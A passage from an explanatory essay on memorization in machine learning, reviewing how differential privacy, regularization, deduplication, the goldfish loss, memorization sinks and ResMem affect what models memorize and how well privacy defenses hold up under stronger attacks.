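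The noise in all the other directions is probably the problem. If the experiment used the smallest GPT-2, training changed about 85 million parameters, so the noise in each step was about 144 times as long as the largest possible sum of the gradients. Noise on that scale can ruin the features that predictions depend on. In VaultGemma's training, the noise was only about 4% as long as the largest possible sum, because the batches were much larger.

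The definition of differential privacy does not explain the failure either. The privacy unit was one training example, so 60 copies of a fact at ε = 6 have a combined ε of 360, which permits a model to learn the fact almost perfectly. The experiment therefore shows how badly DP-SGD can work with very little data, but not how many times a fact must be repeated for a model trained with differential privacy to learn it. A more informative test would place invented facts at known frequencies in a large training set and use batches like VaultGemma's.

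### Equal budgets, unequal memorization

Two private models with the same ε can also differ widely in what they memorize. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models many times with the same privacy guarantee but different batch sizes, learning rates and numbers of steps. They trained GPT-2 on Enron emails and tested whether it could reproduce details such as phone numbers. They trained Llama 2 on profiles of invented authors and asked it which genre each author wrote in.

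The comparison included only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in prediction. Even so, at ε = 8, some versions of Llama 2 7B correctly named the genres of more than 80% of the authors in the dataset, while others named almost none. These versions were trained on four paraphrased copies of the dataset, so each fact appeared in several examples, and the combined privacy guarantee for each fact was much weaker than ε = 8.

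Memorization increased most with the learning rate, less with the number of steps and least with the batch size. For a fixed number of processed examples, larger batches with fewer steps therefore led to less memorization. Hu and colleagues used these patterns to choose among models of sufficient quality, and the models they chose revealed less than those with the best predictions.

In one analysis, memorization had almost no correlation (−0.05) with how well a model predicted new text, so remembering more private details brought these models little or no gain in average accuracy. This is consistent with Feldman's theory, in which many memorized details are useless. For example, one Enron employee's phone number hardly ever helps predict another email.

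The cause of the variation is uncertain. The calculated ε is an upper limit, so the true protection of the finished models may differ. Hu and colleagues estimated this protection by attacking the models, but their estimates barely correlated with the measured memorization (−0.13). Gomez and colleagues showed that a single pair (ε, δ) does not fully describe a training run's protection, which is another possible cause.

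The privacy parameter ε is hard to use as a safety standard in practice because testing one model reveals little about another with the same ε. A model with a smaller ε can even leak more of its training data than one with a larger ε, if its training settings favour memorization.

### Private training for a keyboard

Differential privacy appears to reduce accuracy much less in Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, which uses small language models to correct words and suggest the next one. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a new way of training these models. Phones upload encrypted text, and only approved programs running on protected hardware can decrypt it. In the older system, the phones computed the gradients themselves.

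Google measures Gboard's privacy budget in zCDP, another scale on which smaller numbers mean stronger protection. The new English model had a budget of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new model did not noticeably change how fast people typed or how often they altered its suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

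The threefold reduction in the zCDP budget, ρ, is smaller when converted to the more familiar ε. The standard conversion is ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)). With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the new model has an ε of about 4.7 and the old one about 8.3. Because both models are private, the test measures only the accuracy lost by strengthening privacy, not the total loss relative to a model without it.

Much of the improvement came from better scheduling. The older system had to use whichever phones were charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so some took part far more often than others. The new system collects the uploads first and can spread their use evenly. Over 5,000 rounds, no device took part more than three times, compared with a maximum of eight in the older system. The minimum gap between two uses of the same device rose from 561 rounds to 1,822.

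The algorithm uses correlated noise, which partly cancels over time, and it works best when each device takes part rarely and at long intervals. For a zCDP budget of 0.232, the new schedule needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, whereas the old one would have needed 9.54. Google could therefore strengthen the privacy guarantee while adding less noise than before. The new system also used text from more devices, with 17.8 million for a Japanese model compared with 8.5 million under the old system.

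The task also suits private training. The models have at most 10 million parameters, and the English model in the scheduling comparison learned from 11.8 million uploads. A phrase that 1% of those users type would appear on about 118,000 devices, so the model can learn it without relying much on any one device. A keyboard can save people time by suggesting common words well, and it doesn't need to store rare facts, such as the author of an obscure book, to do so.

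The usability measures are averages over millions of people, so they would hardly change if the model stopped suggesting a rare surname or a word from a small dialect. Daly and colleagues did not report results by word frequency or by group of users, so it is unclear whether the stronger guarantee reduced usability only slightly for all words or mainly for words that few people type.

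## Regularization, deduplication and other limits without a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy is only one way to limit memorization. Ordinary training usually includes some regularization, and developers of language models have added methods to reduce word-for-word copying. These methods often leave average accuracy unchanged or improve it. Feldman's lower bound on error holds for any algorithm, private or not, so a method that stays close to the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data must still let the model memorize singletons' labels and limit something else.

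### What it costs to fit an isolated example

Weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ times the squared length of the parameter vector. A linear model shows what this does to rare examples. Suppose that *k* of the *n* training examples share a feature that no other example has, and that the model can fit their labels only by raising the feature's weight *w* from 0 to 1. With squared error, training minimizes

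(*k*/*n*)(1 − *w*)² + λ*w*²,

so the best weight is *k*/(*k* + λ*n*). The penalty for raising the weight is the same whether one example benefits or a hundred.

Early stopping ends training while the training loss is still falling. When *k* examples share a feature, each one pushes the feature's weight up, so gradient descent raises the weight *k* times as fast as it would if only one example had the feature. The table compares the two methods when each is set so that the model almost fully fits a feature shared by 100 examples.

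| Examples that share the feature | Weight under weight decay | Weight under early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A classifier only has to rank the right label first, so a weight of 0.5 may be enough. Weight decay can therefore make a network less confident about the nightjar without changing the label it predicts.

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step and scales up the rest to compensate. In the same linear model, it treats rare and common features alike, because it disturbs a feature only in the examples that have it. Instead, it penalizes reliance on a few units. If each unit is off half the time, a label that depends on one unit reaches a weight of 0.5, whether one example supports it or a hundred do, while a label spread over ten units reaches a combined weight of 0.91.

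Data augmentation prevents the network from tying a label to one exact pattern of pixels, so fitting an arbitrary label takes more capacity. This may be an advantage for a useful singleton. A network that labels every crop of the nightjar photograph "bird" should be more likely to recognize another nightjar, and Feldman's argument depends on this link between fitting a rare example and classifying similar ones correctly.

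None of these methods hides whether an example was in the training set. In the linear model with weight decay, adding the singleton always moves the weight from 0 to 0.5. No noise masks the change, so someone who knows the other examples can tell with certainty whether the singleton was included.

### Random labels and true labels

Early experiments on regularization tested whether networks could fit random labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard image networks can reach zero training error on such labels, and concluded that explicit regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalization gap. *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that networks still fitted random labels when dropout switched off half the units in their fully connected layers. Networks trained with a variant of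 dropout that removes unneeded weights could also represent the random labels, but fitted them only when training started from a network that had already learned them.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tested whether regularization could stop networks from fitting random labels without harming their ability to learn from true ones. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels, using many strengths of weight decay, dropout and added noise. Dropout worked best, especially when combined with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause errors. Dropout could greatly reduce how well the networks fit random labels while keeping accuracy on new, correctly labelled images about the same.

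As Feldman replied, nearly all of these networks still fitted the true training labels, with a generalization gap of at least about 22 points. The two exceptions were networks whose input images had been partly blanked out or covered with noise, which reached about 97% training accuracy. These were also the only two cases in which the networks that were worse at fitting random labels did worse on real data.

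The two findings are compatible because fitting random labels requires much more memorization. If 50,000 images are labeled at random from ten classes, guessing gets only a tenth right, so a network must memorize the equivalent of 45,000 labels to fit them all. A generalization gap of 22 points on the true labels corresponds to memorizing about 11,000. A regularizer can therefore prevent a network from fitting random labels and still allow this smaller amount of memorization.

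Another of Arpit and colleagues' experiments fits the long-tail theory better than their conclusion suggests. Using 1,000 handwritten digits, they measured how strongly each training example affected the loss later in training. Nearly every example had a large effect when the data were random, but only some did when the data were real. They took this as a sign that the network was probably not memorizing the real data, or not in the same way. But if most digits share patterns and a few are isolated, a network that memorizes only the isolated ones should produce the same result.

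They also replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones. The networks' accuracy on new data peaked before they had fitted the training set, then fell. Early stopping helps here because many of the labels learned late are wrong. On clean data with a long tail, the labels learned late would include correct labels for rare examples such as the nightjar. Li and colleagues similarly criticize privacy methods that suppress the memorization of noise but also discard valid, atypical examples.

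The effect of data augmentation on these results is less clear. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) points out that the early random-label studies, including the one by Arpit and colleagues, did not use augmentation, although all the leading ImageNet networks of the time did.

### Linear regression below the noise level

A regularizer that keeps training error at the level of the label noise may seem ideal, because any closer fit must reproduce some of the noise. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi show in *Memorize to Generalize* that this can be too much regularization. They study linear regression under these assumptions:

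- There are more parameters than examples, and the ratio of the two approaches a fixed number γ > 1 as both grow.
- The input features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and bounded fourth moments. An extension allows correlated features if no direction has vanishing variance.
- The true parameters are random, with mean 0 and an average squared length of 1. Each label is the true linear prediction plus independent noise of variance σ².
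- The predictions are linear in the training labels. If the parameters and the noise are Gaussian, the result covers essentially any method.

Memorization here means low training error. When the noise is small, a model can predict optimally only if its mean squared training error is no higher than about

σ⁴/(σ² + 1 − 1/γ).

With twice as many parameters as examples and σ² = 0.01, this is about 0.0002, or a fiftieth of the noise variance. Each label contains information about the parameters that the other labels do not, so when the noise is low, a model that does not fully fit a label loses more signal than noise.

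The best method is ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Its training error is at the threshold, not zero, so a perfect fit is not optimal either. With the right amount of weight decay, the training error is still far below the noise level.

In this example, fitting the training data less closely adds little prediction error. By the paper's formula, the best model with a training error of 0.01 has a prediction error about 0.0017 above the optimum. The optimum is about 0.51, on a scale where always predicting zero gives 1, because the data carry no information about half of the directions in parameter space. The theorem shows that exact optimality requires memorization, but a nearly optimal model can memorize much less. The theorem's setting has no rare subpopulations, and Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi leave classification as an open problem.

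### Removing duplicate text

Much of the worrying memorization in language models is verbatim copying, and a large part of it comes from repeated text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence that appeared 61,036 times in C4, a large collection of web text. They removed duplicates in two ways. One method sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, which places repeated strings next to each other, then deletes repeats of at least 50 tokens. The other finds documents that share most of their short word sequences, such as pages that differ only in a name or a date.

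They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on each version of C4 and had them generate text without a prompt. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) tested two of these models, generating 1 million samples from each. The table combines the results.

| | Original C4 | Near-duplicate documents removed | Repeated strings removed |
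|---|---|---|---|
| Copied tokens after one pass over the data | 1.926% | 0.189% | 0.138% |
| Copied tokens after two passes | 1.571% | 0.264% | 0.168% |
| Different 400-character training passages reproduced | 1,427,212 | not tested | 68,090 |

The models trained on deduplicated data predicted most new text at least as well as the original model. On Wikipedia text, removing repeated strings lowered perplexity by almost 3 points, while perplexity varied by about 1 point between training runs of a smaller model.

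Deduplication can both reduce memorization and improve accuracy because extra copies take up training steps and capacity that the model could use for other text. A sentence that appears 61,036 times gets 61,036 times the weight of a sentence that appears once, but almost no new text contains it. Copying also increases more than proportionally with the number of duplicates. Kandpal and colleagues found that models produced a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one.

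This does not conflict with the long-tail theory, because deduplication keeps one copy of each text and the model can still learn from every singleton. By the leave-one-out definition, a passage with 1,000 copies has a memorization score near zero even if the model can recite it, because removing one copy changes almost nothing. Removing 999 copies makes the passage a singleton, so its score may rise while the risk of extraction falls.

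Deduplication can make models worse at predicting text that recurs. Lee and colleagues found this for models trained on deduplicated data when the test documents had near-copies in the original training data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) trained small models on 100 million different tokens and found a higher test loss when the tokens came from a more thoroughly deduplicated version of C4. The test set was ordinary C4, so duplicates in it may explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues also warn that credits and source notes often repeat across documents, so removing repeats could leave a model with the content but not its attribution. They did not test tasks that depend on memorized facts, such as answering questions without looking anything up.

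*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested the models of Lee and colleagues and confirmed that deduplication reduced memorization, but the models still memorized some frequently repeated text. The paper attributes this to duplicates that the search missed, since it is hard to find every duplicate in hundreds of gigabytes of data.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

The goldfish loss keeps repeated text in the training data but leaves one in every *k* tokens out of the training loss (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024, *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*). The model still reads these tokens as context for later ones, but is never trained to predict them. When it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each missing token, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of its output diverge from the original.

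The effect builds up over a long passage. Suppose a model correctly predicts each memorized token with probability 0.999 and each token omitted from training with probability 0.95. After ordinary training, it would reproduce a 256-token passage 77% of the time. If training omitted every third token, it would do so about 1% of the time.

The method must omit the same tokens each time a passage appears, or the model will eventually learn all of them. Hans and colleagues therefore decide whether to omit a token by applying a fixed hash function to the tokens just before it, for example the previous 13. A news article copied to many websites then has the same gaps everywhere, even if the headers and advertisements around it differ.

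In a stress test, a model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. With ordinary training it memorized 84 of the articles word for word, and with a quarter of the tokens omitted it memorized none. In a more realistic test, a model with 1.1 billion parameters was trained on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 passages that each appeared 50 times. When a third or a quarter of the tokens were omitted, it reproduced little more of these passages than a model that had never seen them.

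Scores on standard benchmarks were not systematically lower. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, adding the Wikipedia passages helped the goldfish models as much as the ordinary one. The method slows training because the model learns from fewer tokens. A model that omits a quarter of its tokens has to process 26.7 billion to match the ordinary model's loss on new text after 20 billion.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared ordinary training with a goldfish loss that left out only 2% of the tokens, in models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The test gave each model 50 tokens of a book and scored its next 500 against the original, with 1 meaning a perfect copy. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8-billion model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. Benchmark scores were similar or slightly better with the goldfish loss. But when only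 2% of tokens are omitted, about 36% of 50-token stretches contain no omitted token, so a model may still be able to reproduce short passages.

These benchmarks do not measure the effect on rare facts. Suppose a fact depends on one token, such as a surname, and training omits a quarter of tokens. If only one passage states the fact, there is a 25% chance that the model never learns to predict the surname from it, however many identical copies there are. If three differently worded passages state it, the chance that training omits the surname in all three is about 1.6%. The goldfish loss should therefore weaken the model's knowledge of rare facts most, as private training does, though much less severely.

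### Confining memorized text to removable neurons

Memorized text would be simpler to remove after training if the model stored it separately. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found that ordinary training does not reliably separate it. They trained small models on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times, and then tried to find and switch off the neurons that held the repeated stories. This damaged the models' general ability more than removing memorized strings of random tokens did. The repeated stories resemble the rest of the data, so the models seem to store them with the same features they use for ordinary prediction.

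They next reserved some neurons for the repeated stories and let those stories update only those neurons. The model learned less because the other neurons learned nothing from the repeated text. Switching off the reserved neurons still harmed the model's predictions, because the other neurons had adapted to their presence during training.

Memorization sinks avoid both problems. Every sequence updates the shared neurons, but each also activates its own small set of extra neurons. An identifier selects this set, which stays off for other sequences. Patterns that a sequence shares with other text build up in the shared neurons. Details specific to the sequence tend to fade there, because training on other sequences overwrites them, but they remain in the sequence's own neurons. Switching off all the extra neurons after training removes much of the memorized text.

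Ghosal and colleagues tested this in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on web text with some repeated stories. After ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. In models trained with sinks, switching off the extra neurons closed more than half of this gap. The model predicted new text as well as the ordinary model, and much better than a model trained on deduplicated data. In this case, the model had learned something useful from repetition that was lost with deduplication.

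The result is a proof of concept, since up to half the gap remained. The method also needs to recognize each repeated sequence during training, although it tolerated errors in up to 10% of the identifiers. The repeated stories were typical text, and memorizing their details hardly helps a model with anything else. If a sink stored the only statement of a rare fact, switching it off would remove the fact too.

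### Moving memorization into a separate memory

Instead of discarding what a network cannot learn from general patterns, a system can store it elsewhere. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ResMem*, do this in three steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. For each training example, store the network's internal representation and its residual, which is the correct answer minus the probabilities the network predicted.
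3. For a new example, find the most similar stored examples, average their residuals, giving closer ones more weight, and add the result to the network's prediction.

On CIFAR-100, adding the memory raised a small network's accuracy from 56.5% to 59.7%. It corrected 5.9% of the test predictions and made 2.7% wrong that had been right. Many of the corrected predictions had been nearly right, such as "poppy" for a rose. For language, a memory of 1.6 billion tokens raised a small model's next-token accuracy from 38.0% to 40.9%, slightly above that of the next larger model without a memory. A large model gained only 0.8 points, perhaps because it had already learned more of what the memory could supply.

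The combined CIFAR-100 system fits every training label and has a test accuracy of about 60%, so its average label memorization is about 0.4, however much the network alone has memorized. The memory contains an entry for each of the 50,000 training images and takes up 15 megabytes, compared with 2.5 for running the network. Memorization is easier to inspect in the memory than in the network, but anyone who wants to protect the training images has to protect the memory as well.

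ResMem is weaker evidence that single examples matter. The CIFAR-100 system averages over up to 53 neighbours, so much of the gain may come from small groups of similar images. Yang and colleagues also chose small networks and large datasets, so the networks could not fit all the data themselves.

### Testing the most exposed examples

Confidence in a method without a privacy guarantee depends on the strength of the attacks used to test it, and average results can hide the examples most at risk. Suppose an attack recognizes every member of the most exposed 1% of a training set and guesses on the rest. It identifies 50.5% of all members, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing, yet 500 people in a training set of 50,000 have no protection. They are likely to have unusual records. A defence that leaves such records memorized can look private on average, and the memorization can also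 preserve the model's accuracy on rare examples.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-examined five defences that give up formal guarantees with the aim of improving accuracy. Earlier evaluations had used weak attacks, had not measured leakage for the most vulnerable examples, and had not compared the defences with a practical version of DP-SGD. Stronger tests found about ten times as much leakage. None of the five could compete with DP-SGD tuned for high accuracy, even though this version used too little noise for its formal guarantee to be meaningful. One likely reason is that DP-SGD clips the gradient of every example, including the most unusual ones.

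The goldfish loss can prevent a model from reciting a passage without hiding that the passage was in its training data. How well it hides this depends on the attack. Hans and colleagues tried to identify Wikipedia passages that had been repeated in training, while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of new ones. An attack based on the model's loss found more than 95% of the repeated passages after ordinary training, but under 10% when the goldfish loss omitted a third or a quarter of the tokens. A second attack, which also measures how easily a text compresses, still found well over 60% after goldfish training.

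Deduplication has a similar weakness. Kandpal and colleagues tested three ways to detect which of a model's outputs were copied from its training data. Deduplication made two of them much less effective, but the AUC of the best one, which compares the model with a second language model, fell only from 88% to 87%. The model trained on deduplicated data copied far fewer passages, but the ones it did copy may have been unusual enough to be easy to spot.

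DP-SGD protects a passage less with every additional copy in the training data, so it does not replace these methods. Kandpal and colleagues therefore consider deduplication necessary even for private training. Hans and colleagues note that the goldfish loss can still keep a model from reciting a document that appears many times, as long as training omits the same tokens from every copy.
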